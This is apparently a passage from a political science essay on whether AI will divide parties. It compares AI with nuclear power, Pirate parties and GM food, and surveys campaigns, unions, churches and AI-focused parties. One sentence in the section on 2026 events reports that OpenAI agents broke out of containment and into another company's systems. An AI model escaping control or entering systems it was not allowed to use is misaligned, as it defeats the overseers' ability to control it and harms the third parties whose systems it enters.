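Both theories assume that voters take their lead from politicians. In the standard account, John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, people receive political messages, accept those that suit their outlook, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller kept this model but conceded that the book had given too little weight to opinions that politicians cannot easily shape. Politicians' influence may therefore vary between AI issues. Few people can judge for themselves whether a model might escape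 human control, so many will rely on politicians they trust, but people can notice a higher electricity bill without a party pointing it out.

### From compromise to party lines in American states

American state legislatures began to regulate AI before either party had a settled view. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and followed four sets of proposals in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings and votes. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted replied, so the survey percentages are rough. In the survey, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties differed on methods, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans supporting formal government regulation.

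Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers": how legislators define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue ends up in.

In 2019 Idaho passed a law on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators and witnesses disputed that racial bias was a real problem, and the bill narrowly passed committee. Its Republican sponsor replaced the requirement with one that the public be able to inspect how the software worked, and the bill then passed unanimously. It had an unusual ally in the bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail. Companies threatened by a technology can make regulating it acceptable to Republicans, who were generally more inclined than Democrats to listen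 to business.

In Illinois, Republican support for regulating AI in hiring varied with the policy tool. In 2019, legislators from both parties agreed to require employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A Republican supporter called it "dipping our toe in the water" because it carried no fee or enforcement. A small group of Republicans still voted against it.

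In 2021 Colorado passed a law on discrimination in insurance pricing by a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, and no academics appeared. In 2022 the state paused new purchases of facial recognition by police forces and public schools, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance law voted for the pause. Six academics spoke or wrote in support, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. Including schools also helped, because it kept the bill from becoming another argument about policing. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that a bill's supporters attach a new issue to whichever policy area is most favourable to them.

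Compromise came early because the problem was vague, no party had claimed the issue, AI developers lobbied poorly and the proposed rules were light. Some of the agreement was superficial. Republicans could accept a duty to notify people as a way to approve the use of AI and prevent stricter rules, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards stricter rules, so the agreement could last only until somebody proposed them. By then AI had become tied to subjects such as racial discrimination, on which the parties already disagreed, and the industry had learned to lobby. The study covers only laws that passed, so it probably understates how often party conflict stopped a bill.

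*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Here too, Republicans and Democrats mostly expected the same harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy.

### Challengers, governments or events

Hobolt and de Vries expect outsiders to lead and the large parties to respond. The writers on public administration whom Lemke and colleagues review instead advise governments to lead, by controlling the agenda from an early stage and involving likely opponents. Otherwise, they argue, every group defines the problem differently and the resulting rules do not fit together. Lemke and colleagues found little sign that Germany's government managed this, since ministries mostly kept to their own fields and business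 groups pressed for their own concerns. Experts have a better record in the American cases, though the academics' role in Colorado was to make a law easier for both parties to support. If experts lead, a division between parties may come later or not at all.

Dennison and Kriesi (2023) doubt that politicians of any kind have so much influence. Using data from 28 European countries, they argue that changes in society determine which issues the public cares about, and that public concern shapes what parties talk about more than the reverse. The American surveys lend some support to this. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds of interviews that Hatz and colleagues conducted. In one year, the share of officials who wanted AI regulated rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. A challenger party is unlikely to explain these increases. ChatGPT's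 release may have contributed, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if events determine when the public starts to worry about AI and politicians determine whether that worry becomes a dispute between parties. The officials in these surveys moved in the same direction.

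## What became of disputes over nuclear power, file sharing and genetically modified food

Past disputes over new technologies in Western Europe had very different effects on party politics. Opposition to nuclear power helped create Green parties that still sit in parliaments. Anger over the policing of file sharing, the copying of music and films between internet users, produced Pirate parties that won seats within a few years and soon lost most of them. Genetically modified (GM) food was widely disliked but hardly affected how people voted.

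### Nuclear power in Germany and France

In West Germany, opposition to nuclear power began with people who lived near planned reactors. In February 1975 winegrowers and farmers occupied a building site at Wyhl, a village in the state of Baden-Württemberg, and students from nearby Freiburg joined them. Police cleared the site, but thousands of people took it back. A court then halted the work, and the state government eventually abandoned the plant. Protesters used similar methods elsewhere, including at Gorleben, where the authorities wanted to store nuclear waste. By the autumn of 1979 the movement drew more than 100,000 people to a demonstration in Bonn.

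These people had no party to vote for, because the governing coalition of Social Democrats and liberal Free Democrats was building reactors and the opposition Christian Democrats wanted more of them. Activists ran their own lists of candidates in local and state elections and founded a federal Green party in January 1980. That March the Greens entered Baden-Württemberg's parliament with 5.3 per cent of the vote, according to *Ergebnisse früherer Landtagswahlen*, the federal returning officer's record of state elections.

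The Greens won their first seats in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 6 March 1983. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and a second for a party. A party that wins at least 5 per cent of second votes gets seats in proportion to them. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Election to the 10th German Bundestag* gives the Greens 5.6 per cent of second votes and 28 of the 520 seats. They had 4.1 per cent of first votes and won no constituency, so under British rules they would have had no seats.

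The party drew members from the peace and women's movements as well as the environmental one, and American nuclear missiles were at least as prominent in its 1983 campaign as power stations. *Pressekonferenz von Otto Schily, Petra Kelly und Reiner Trampert (7. März 1983)*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes an ideologically mixed movement on the day after the election. Schily was one of the pragmatists, or "Realos", and wanted a coalition with the Social Democrats, while Kelly and Trampert belonged to the fundamentalist "Fundis". Green voters tended to be young and well educated, and many worked in teaching, health or social services. Few of the winegrowers at Wyhl fitted that description, so the people who kept the party alive were largely not the ones who had started the protest.

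Germany's large parties were slow to turn against nuclear power. The Social Democrats decided to give it up in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, and passed a law to do so in coalition with the Greens in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' working lives in 2010 but reversed the decision within months, after the accident at Fukushima in March 2011. In Baden-Württemberg's state election two weeks later, the Greens won 24.2 per cent of the vote, up from 11.7 per cent in 2006, and soon had their first state premier. The Bundestag then voted by a large majority to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023.

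Winning the argument over nuclear power does not seem to have harmed the Greens. In Baden-Württemberg they won 30.3 per cent of the vote in 2016 and 32.6 per cent in 2021, when climate change and the premier's popularity mattered far more than nuclear power, which parliament had already settled. The dispute has since partly returned, because the radical right Alternative for Germany campaigns for nuclear power and many Christian Democrats think closing the plants was a mistake.

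France also had angry local residents and large demonstrations. Its government announced a huge reactor programme in 1974 without first putting it to parliament. In 1977 a police grenade killed a demonstrator at Creys-Malville, and in 1980 the people of Plogoff in Brittany fought the police for weeks over a planned plant. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, cancelled the Plogoff plant after he won the presidency in 1981 but kept most of the programme. The Gaullists valued nuclear power for the independence it gave France, and the Communists and their allied trade union valued the jobs. The French Greens won their first seats in the National Assembly only in 1997, through a pact with the Socialists. In 2022 President Emmanuel Macron announced six new reactors.

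The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements in France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States in 1986 and attributed much of the difference between them to institutions. France and West Germany both gave opponents little say in planning reactors, but French governments could push their plans through, while West German courts and state governments could delay reactor plans for years. The delays gave the German movement time to organise and some victories.

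### File sharing and the Pirate parties

Rick Falkvinge founded the Swedish Pirate Party in January 2006, and imitators followed in more than 50 countries. The founders took their name from the music and film industries' insult for people who share files (Otjes 2019, *All on the Same Boat?*). The parties wanted to legalise non-commercial copying, protect privacy against companies and the state, and give citizens a more direct say in politics. They were issue entrepreneurs, as the previous section uses the term.

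The Pirate Party won 0.63 per cent in Sweden's 2006 general election. Three events then helped it. A surveillance law provoked a revolt inside the governing parties (EPERN, a network of researchers on European elections, 2009). In April 2009 a new law made internet providers hand over data that copyright holders could use to trace file sharers (EDRi, *More voices in the EP for digital rights*, 2009). The same month a court convicted the men behind The Pirate Bay, a popular file-sharing site. In June the party won 7.13 per cent in the European Parliament election (The Local, *Introducing the Pirate Party*, 2010). The Local also quoted a political analyst who saw a new divide in Swedish politics. In the general election fifteen months later, the party won less than 1 per cent.

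| Election | Pirate share of the vote (%) | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, general election, 2006 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Sweden, European election, 2009 | 7.13 | 1, later 2 |
| Sweden, general election, 2010 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Berlin, state election, 2011 | 8.9 | 15 |
| Saarland, state election, 2012 | 7.4 | 4 |
| Schleswig-Holstein, state election, 2012 | 8.2 | 6 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, state election, 2012 | 7.8 | 20 |
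| Germany, federal election, 2013 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Germany, federal election, 2017 | 0.4 | 0 |

The German Pirate Party rose and fell just as fast. When it entered Berlin's state parliament, it was the first wholly new party to enter a state parliament in a decade, according to Forschungsgruppe Wahlen's *Wahl zum Berliner Abgeordnetenhaus* (2011). Some observers thought up to 12 per cent of Germans might vote for it at the next federal election. By 2017 it had lost all its seats in state parliaments.

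The Pirates' voters were young but otherwise had little in common. *Parteienmonitor Aktuell* (2011), published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, found that the party won 13 per cent of unemployed voters and 14 per cent of self-employed voters in Berlin.

Otjes tested what explained support for Pirate parties, using six surveys covering 11 countries and 43,786 respondents. In the 2014 European Election Studies, among people asked how they would vote in a national election, the most politically distrustful had about 16 times the odds of voting Pirate as the most trusting. Those most concerned about privacy had about 4 times the odds of those least concerned. The model's coefficients, 2.76 for distrust and 1.38 for privacy, are the natural logarithms of these odds ratios. Distrust was a stronger predictor than concern about privacy in most of the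 models, and year of birth was stronger than both.

The exception is the European Parliament vote, where privacy multiplied the odds of voting Pirate by about 31 and distrust by about 12. Many people see these elections as a chance to make a point without choosing a government, so the Pirates' own issue may have counted for more there. But these estimates come from 1,716 respondents in Sweden and Germany.

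Otjes also reports that practically no Pirate voters were born before 1985. That can't be true of the party's best results, because people under 27 were only about a tenth of Berlin's voters in 2011, and nearly all of them would have had to vote Pirate to produce the party's result there.

One explanation for the Pirate parties' collapse is that file sharing became less of an issue and paid streaming gave people an easy, legal alternative. Kühl (2017), in *Die Tücken der Transparenz*, blames the German party's organisation, above all its commitment to doing everything in the open. Otjes notes that radical right parties in Sweden and Germany mobilised the same distrust of politicians. *Where have all the Pirates gone?* (2026) compares Spain with Germany and Poland with Czechia, and traces the parties' fortunes to their dealings with rival parties and social movements. Surveillance and intellectual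 property have become more pressing since 2012, partly because of AI, so a lack of relevant issues is a poor explanation.

Demker (2013) considered the more hopeful possibility that the Pirates were a new party family based on new divisions in the information society. The research provides little evidence for this. The Pirates' support came more from young people's impatience with politicians than from a group with a stake in digital rights, and other parties could appeal to that impatience just as well. Poor organisation probably sped up a decline that was likely anyway.

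The Pirate parties that lasted longest had moved beyond internet issues. The Czech Pirates won 10.79 per cent in 2017, and NDI's *Czech Pirate Party* records that they largely left digital issues out of that campaign and talked about corruption and transparency instead. Maskarinec (2020) found them strongest in larger towns with low unemployment, often in places that used to favour the right. Iceland's Pirates reached 14.5 per cent in 2016, after a banking collapse and a series of scandals, but lost all their seats in 2024. Luxembourg's Pirates took three seats in 2023, but a year later their two leaders fell out and the party went into crisis. *From Breakthrough to Breakdown?* (Kies and Dumont, 2026) used a survey of 1,544 people and found that the Luxembourg party's appeal came mainly from political alienation, and that its supporters cared more about citizen participation than digital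 rights.

The dispute over file sharing survives mostly in policy. *European Pirate Parties and the Politics of Communication* (2015) credits the Pirates with an important contribution to European rules on the rights of internet users. Other parties were already taking up the cause, and EDRi, a digital rights network, counted the Greens, the Liberal Democrats and the UK Independence Party among its supporters in the European Parliament in 2009. In 2012 that parliament rejected ACTA, an international agreement against counterfeiting and piracy that had drawn street protests, by 478 votes to 39, a majority large enough that the cause no longer needed its own party.

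### Genetically modified food

GM food reached European shops in large quantities in 1996, when American exporters shipped soya that mixed modified and ordinary beans. Britain's government had admitted a few months earlier that people could probably catch a fatal illness from cattle with "mad cow" disease, so people had little trust in official assurances about food. Greenpeace and other environmental groups led the campaign against GM food, and in France the farmers' leader José Bové went to prison for destroying GM crops.

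Green parties took up the issue of GM food early, but they were never alone in this. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands, and EU governments approved no new GM crops for about six years from 1998. EU laws passed in 2003 required labels on food with GM ingredients, except for accidental traces. In 2008 France, under a conservative president, banned the only GM maize that European farmers grew commercially, and in 2009 a conservative minister from Bavaria banned it in Germany. Hungary's nationalist government put a commitment to GM-free agriculture in the 2011 constitution. In 2015 the EU let its members ban GM crops on their own territory, and more than half did so on all or part of it.

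Surveys found dislike of GM food across social classes and among the supporters of most parties, so it is hard to find a social base for a party divide over it. The main backers of GM food were seed companies, scientists and some large farmers, and shoppers noticed no improvement in price or taste. Governments therefore lost few votes by banning it.

The EU's rules on genetically modified food outlasted the controversy, and legislators still disagree about them. In 2024 the European Parliament voted by 307 to 263 to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, with most of the centre-right in favour and the Greens and the left against. The parties are divided on this issue, but it has never been an important reason for many people to vote for one of them.

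### What separated the disputes

| Dispute | Repeated decisions | Visible sites | Link to an older divide | Response of the large parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Germany | Licences, waste transports, reactor lifetimes | Many | Environment against growth | Refused for years, then agreed |
| Nuclear power, France | Mostly taken by central government | Many | Weak, since much of the left was in favour | Cancelled one plant, kept the programme |
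| File sharing | A burst of laws and trials, mainly 2008–12 | Hardly any | Unclear | Accepted part of the demand |
| GM food | Frequent, mostly among officials | A few fields | Weak, with greens and nationalists on one side | Accepted most of it quickly |

An issue can fade despite frequent decisions if politicians can avoid being seen to take them. EU governments have repeatedly voted on GM products for two decades, but officials cast the votes in Brussels committees, and the European Commission decided when governments could not agree. Trains carrying nuclear waste to Gorleben were much harder to ignore. Activists blocked the line year after year, and politicians had to say whether they supported the police.

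Disputes over building sites also drew in people who had no interest in politics until a company wanted to build next to their vineyard. File sharing had no such sites, since a new copyright rule applies everywhere. AI involves both data centres, which American towns vote on in local ballots, and software, which isn't tied to a place. Local anger had limited effect in France, however. The country had many reactors and protests, but the main parties of left and right agreed on nuclear power and the electoral system kept the Greens out of parliament.

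The German Greens could campaign on nuclear power together with peace, feminism and pollution because many of the same people cared about all four. The Pirates' principle of freedom of information gave them no clear position on taxes or pensions, and their members argued over whether they needed one. Environmentalists and nationalists both opposed GM food, though for different reasons, so neither could use the issue against the other.

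The course of these disputes depended heavily on how much the large parties stood to lose by giving way. Germany had invested billions in reactors, and Social Democratic trade unionists worked in them, so the Social Democrats did not turn against nuclear power until 1986, three years after the Greens entered the Bundestag. AI looks more like nuclear power than GM food in this respect, because governments are counting on it for growth and many voters use it.

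Three disputes, or four counting France separately, can disprove some simple claims. GM food shows that a technology can be widely unpopular without dividing parties, and the Pirates show that a new party can win seats in several parliaments without lasting. The cases cannot show which condition mattered most, because only Germany's nuclear dispute had all of them. Choosing cases whose outcomes are already known, as this section does, also tends to turn up conditions that fit.

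The earlier disputes also affected the later ones. By the time GM soya arrived, several countries already had a Green party ready to oppose it, so there was less need for a new party. The same was true of digital rights, and when the Swedish Pirates entered the European Parliament, they sat with the Greens.

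## Who raised the issue: governments, campaign groups and new parties

Protesters, and the new parties that some of them founded, brought the issues of nuclear power and file sharing to parliaments. In the spring of 2023, it was instead researchers and company executives who raised the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe. By November the leaders of Britain, the United States and the European Commission were repeating it, before any sizeable party had fought an election on it.

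### From an open letter to a summit

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. It asked all laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, more than 30,000 people signed the letter. They included Elon Musk, who later founded an AI company.

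In May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a less demanding text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center kept it short because it wanted experts who found it hard to voice such worries to see how many others shared them. The heads of the three leading laboratories signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Six days earlier, all three had met Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, in Downing Street.

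On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Christian Democrat who heads the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that reviews climate science for governments. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report training the largest models and to share safety test results. Two days later Sunak opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test new models.

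The two non-profits, which spoke first, were outsiders in that neither sat in a parliament. But the signatures that mattered most came from people whom prime ministers already invited to meetings, and within politics the central actors led while challenger parties played no part. This doesn't contradict Hobolt and de Vries's theory, which predicts who will start a dispute over an issue, because there was little dispute in 2023. No voter wants a catastrophe, and the Bletchley declaration didn't require anyone to stop building anything. The parties began to disagree once there was a rule that imposed a burden. In their 2024 platform, the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said held back innovation.

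### Governments change the subject

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley's AI Safety Summit. He announced €109 billion of investment in France there. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction warning seventeen months earlier, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI.

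About sixty countries signed a declaration on open and inclusive AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain did so partly because its ministers thought the text was too weak on national security. In the same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the European Commission said it would drop a proposed law on liability for harm from AI.

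Slowing down looked like a bigger disadvantage after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, a few weeks before the Paris summit. Voters were not pressing for caution either, because AI had low salience in late 2024, as Battiston and colleagues found. Governments had taken up AI risk without pressure from voters, so they could drop it without losing votes. Officials still continued much of the work. The first International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, appeared less than two weeks before the summit.

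On European integration, by contrast, governing parties held to a shared policy for decades, and challengers gained by attacking it. With AI, governing parties took up a cause and then dropped it, leaving it open to others.

### Campaigns for a pause and for a ban

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants governments to agree on an international pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its main tactic is street protest, often outside a company's offices, and it does not seek to form a party. Its Swedish branch called demonstrations for 5 December 2026. Hådén (2026), in *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* ("Broad unity government against the AI threats"), asked for cooperation between Sweden's two rival party blocs. The headline refers to the sort of government countries form in wartime.

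ControlAI works mostly through legislators and makes a narrower demand. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, wants to prohibit superintelligence and leave the rest of AI alone, including AI for defence and economic competition. He rejects several company heads' proposal to "pace" development, because he thinks slower progress would still lead to superintelligence. ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both American parties, and Miotti welcomes the bill Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. He also argues that uncontrollable AI would destroy the sovereignty of every nation, "America included", an argument that is easier for a conservative nationalist to accept than one about corporate greed.

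The Future of Life Institute has gone furthest in recruiting people from opposite sides of politics. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own account of the launch, lists Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck beside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Two American evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI also signed. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total later passed 134,000.

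The wording partly explains why such a wide range of people signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply asked for adequate safety measures. Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban. Both can support the same sentence while hoping it leads to different things, as legislators did with early AI laws in American states. The best-known political signatories had also left office, so they no longer had to follow a party line or worry about losing a seat.

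Hardin also reports a poll that the institute released with the statement. Only 5 per cent of Americans supported the current unregulated development, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That conclusion counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was undecided. The 64 per cent figure is a better guide, though it doesn't show whether people would change their vote over AI.

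In March 2026 the institute helped to organise a second text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which makes a wider range of demands. Its 34 principles cover human control, concentrated corporate power and the protection of children. According to TAG24, the coalition behind it wants labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products do serious harm. Trade unions and churches signed as organisations. The institute was also spending $8 million on advertisements aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 per cent wanted a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Campaigners' polls tend to favour their cause, but if these figures are even roughly right, fear of superintelligence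 has spread beyond specialists.

Politicians followed the campaigners this time. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He did so on 3 September 2026, more than ten months after the statement, and Sobel introduced his bill five days later. According to Miotti, even Vance had by then told AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein.

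Events over the summer also helped. A group of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and into another company's systems, and an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that people building superintelligence think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti himself says Coxon's warning woke legislators up. But ControlAI had been circulating its draft in Congress for months, so members who wanted to respond already had a text.

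### Unions, creative workers and churches

Workers were already raising concerns about AI's effect on their jobs when the warnings of extinction appeared. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike on 2 May 2023, four weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, and AI was one of the main disputes. The contract they won that autumn stops studios from making writers use AI or crediting software as an author. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike the same year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Both unions could negotiate these terms without politicians because the studios were their employers.

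Many creative workers have no employer to strike against, but those whose work was used to train a model can sue the AI company or ask for a change in the law. In Britain, ministers proposed in late 2024 to let developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. More than a thousand musicians released a silent album in protest. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, led amendments to a data bill that would have made developers disclose what they had used. Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers backed her, and the Lords passed versions several times. The Labour majority in the Commons removed them each time, and the bill became law without them in June 2025. The Conservatives had been far friendlier to AI developers in government, so their support probably had as much to do with being in opposition as with copyright.

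Unions have much older links to parties. Britain's trade unions helped found the Labour Party, and most American unions support the Democrats. These links get unions a hearing, but they don't always lead to laws. In California, the Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers, twice persuaded the Democratic legislature to pass bills requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving lorries, but the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed both. Some unions now also work on AI with people they would oppose on almost anything else. The American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA signed the same declaration as Bannon.

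The people AI threatens have not formed a single movement. Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry, writing for ZNetwork, point out that a teacher who doubts that AI improves learning has little in common with a novelist suing over copyright or a town fighting a data centre. They think officials and companies gain by calling all these people "anti-tech", because a label is easier to dismiss than a specific complaint about water use. But a shared label, even a hostile one, could also give these critics a common identity, much as the Pirate parties took their name from an insult.

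The Catholic Church has made the most ambitious statement on AI by any religious body. On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, an authoritative letter on a moral question. He compared AI to nuclear technology and said it needed to be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that serve domination and death, according to The Irish Times' *Pope Leo urges new rules to ‘disarm’ artificial intelligence* (2026). The 42,000-word letter calls on governments to regulate AI and condemns choices that sacrifice jobs to profit, according to Common Dreams' *In First Encyclical, Pope Leo Warns Against Unrestrained AI*. It also rejects the idea that an algorithm could make war morally acceptable.

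Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the launch and asked for outside critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing. Anthropic has an interest in looking more ethical than its competitors, but the invitation is another example of how close the industry and its critics can be.

Leo XIII's 1891 letter *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' rights against both unrestrained capitalism and socialism, and Catholic unions and, later, Christian democratic parties built on it. Leo XIV has said that he chose his name partly with that letter and AI in mind. Conditions are now less favourable for a papal letter to shape parties. Far fewer Europeans go to Mass, and the Christian democratic parties that might take up his own letter often govern countries competing for AI investment. In the United States, his letter's themes are closest to those of progressive Democrats, and he has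 clashed with the Trump administration over war. Evangelical leaders, whose congregations mostly vote Republican, have signed the campaigners' statements.

Unlike the campaign groups, unions and churches have millions of members who already feel they belong together. In Bartolini and Mair's terms, they could supply both the social group and the identity that a cleavage needs. But their members joined for other reasons, and most of these organisations have long-standing party ties. If they are the ones who bring worries about AI into politics, the issue will more likely strengthen existing alignments than create a new one.

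### Team Mirai and other parties built on AI

The most successful party founded around AI is in favour of it. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 at the age of 33 and came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes. In May 2025 he founded Team Mirai ("Team Future"). Two months later it won 2.6 per cent of the party-list vote and one seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament. In the general election of 8 February 2026 it took 6.7 per cent of the list vote, about 3.8 million votes, and won 11 of 465 seats, having aimed for five. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) shows that all 11 came from party lists rather than the 289 single-seat constituencies.

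The party would have won two more seats, but it had withdrawn its leading candidate in the Kinki region during the campaign. He had worked for an AI company whose executives police had arrested over accounting fraud, and nobody left on the regional list qualified for them.

Team Mirai has policies on AI and also uses AI in its political work. Schneier (2026), in *Team Mirai and Democracy*, reports that people have spent about 8,000 hours talking to the party's AI interviewer, which asks them about policy so that candidates can learn from their reasoning. The party wants Japan to invest in AI, robotics and self-driving vehicles. It also wants lower social insurance premiums for working-age people, and gives this priority over cutting the consumption tax, so some of its support may have little to do with technology.

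Team Mirai would not count as an issue entrepreneur on Hobolt and de Vries's measure, because the governing Liberal Democratic Party is also keen on AI. Team Mirai claims that it would handle AI better, which is how parties compete over a valence issue. It also has not behaved much like a challenger, since it decides its position bill by bill and voted for the government's extra budget in December 2025 after reaching an agreement on digital policy.

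Sweden's RegleraAI.nu, whose name means "regulate AI now", took the opposite position. It called itself a single-issue party and told voters that the September 2026 parliamentary election could be the country's last. Its founder, Axel Wennström, works as an AI safety engineer in San Francisco, and Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, helped lead it. The party wanted Sweden to press the United States and China for a pause and to set up a national AI safety institute. It did not object to people using existing AI. The party asked volunteers to hand out its ballot papers, but it won no seats. Parties need 4 per cent of the national vote to be sure of any.

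In one of three Saturday programmes that Swedish public radio devoted to AI before the election, Häggström also asked the established parties about a pause. Heath (2026), who also put a question to the politicians, noticed in *Då är loppet redan kört* that they argued readily when a question touched on something familiar and went quiet when it was specific to AI. Asked about the threat to human existence, Erik Slottner, the Christian Democrat minister responsible for digital policy, said he did not share that assessment. If it were true, he added, "the race is already run", since no single minister could influence the Chinese government. Parties usually treat an issue that none of them owns this way, and an outsider with so few votes gave them little reason to change.

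Other "AI parties" have had software as their candidate or leader. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective launched in 2022 with AI-generated policies, needed 20,182 signatures to stand for parliament and at one point had four, according to TRT World's *Can an AI-led Danish party usher in an age of algorithmic politics?*. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, a man who promised to let a chatbot make his decisions as mayor won 327 of 11,036 votes in the 2024 primary, according to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*. These projects raise questions about democracy but have little to do with how parties divide over AI.

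### Why there are so few safety parties

Electoral rules partly explain where new AI parties win seats. A safety party in Britain or the United States would face the winner-take-all voting that kept UKIP to a single seat. Team Mirai would have no seats in Japan's lower house if all of them were filled from constituencies. In the United States it makes more sense to run inside a large party, as Alex Bores did in New York. He campaigned on AI safety and lost a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026, in a year when one industry-backed group alone had raised over $100 million (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

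Kuperman (2025), in *The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US*, argues for a separate party. He responds to the objection that existing parties could adopt the cause by arguing that primaries are so unequal that a third-party candidate has better prospects, and that even a small party could draw media attention. The claim about media attention is plausible, but the claim about winning is not, because third parties have won almost no seats in Congress since the 1940s.

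But electoral rules can't be the whole explanation. In the Netherlands, a party needs only about two-thirds of one per cent of the vote to win a seat in parliament, yet PauseAI, which began there, has stayed a protest movement. The campaigners' choice of tactics probably matters more. They want a government to pass a ban and persuade other governments to do the same, which is easier if nobody in power sees them as a rival. The *Founding Statement* of Britain's AI Safety Voter Alliance commits supporters to use their votes for safer AI but ties the alliance to no party. Australian campaigners took a similar approach in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, which asked voters to email their local candidates for their positions. A party would also need policies on issues such as pensions and immigration, and each policy would drive away some signatories of the superintelligence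 statement.

In *We Built Green Parties to protect the Environment*, Andrea Venzon, who co-founded the pan-European party Volt, argues that politicians avoid AI because they either know too little about the technology to discuss it or fear that its use in public administration would end the favours and contracts that give them influence. This might explain why established parties avoid the subject, but it doesn't explain why outsiders, who have no such favours to protect, have founded so few parties to address it.

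The way people talk about catastrophic risk may also make it hard to build a party around the issue. Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied the public statements of influential technology commentators and found that they tend to present everyone as equally affected by AI. The commentators also describe AI as an agent in its own right, which hides the people who develop it. A party needs somebody to represent and somebody to oppose, and fear for jobs provides both in a way that this talk of catastrophic risk does not. One reader who replied to Kuperman expected a political campaign for AI safety to become much more promising if heavy job losses came before AI systems capable of taking over.

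It may be too early to expect a successful party focused on AI. Five years passed between the occupation at Wyhl and the founding of West Germany's Green party, and less than four have passed since the first open letter. The German Greens also benefited from the opposition of every large party. AI campaigners are trying to win support in all the main parties, and if they succeed, voters who care about the issue will have no reason to prefer one party to another.

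## What party families say about AI

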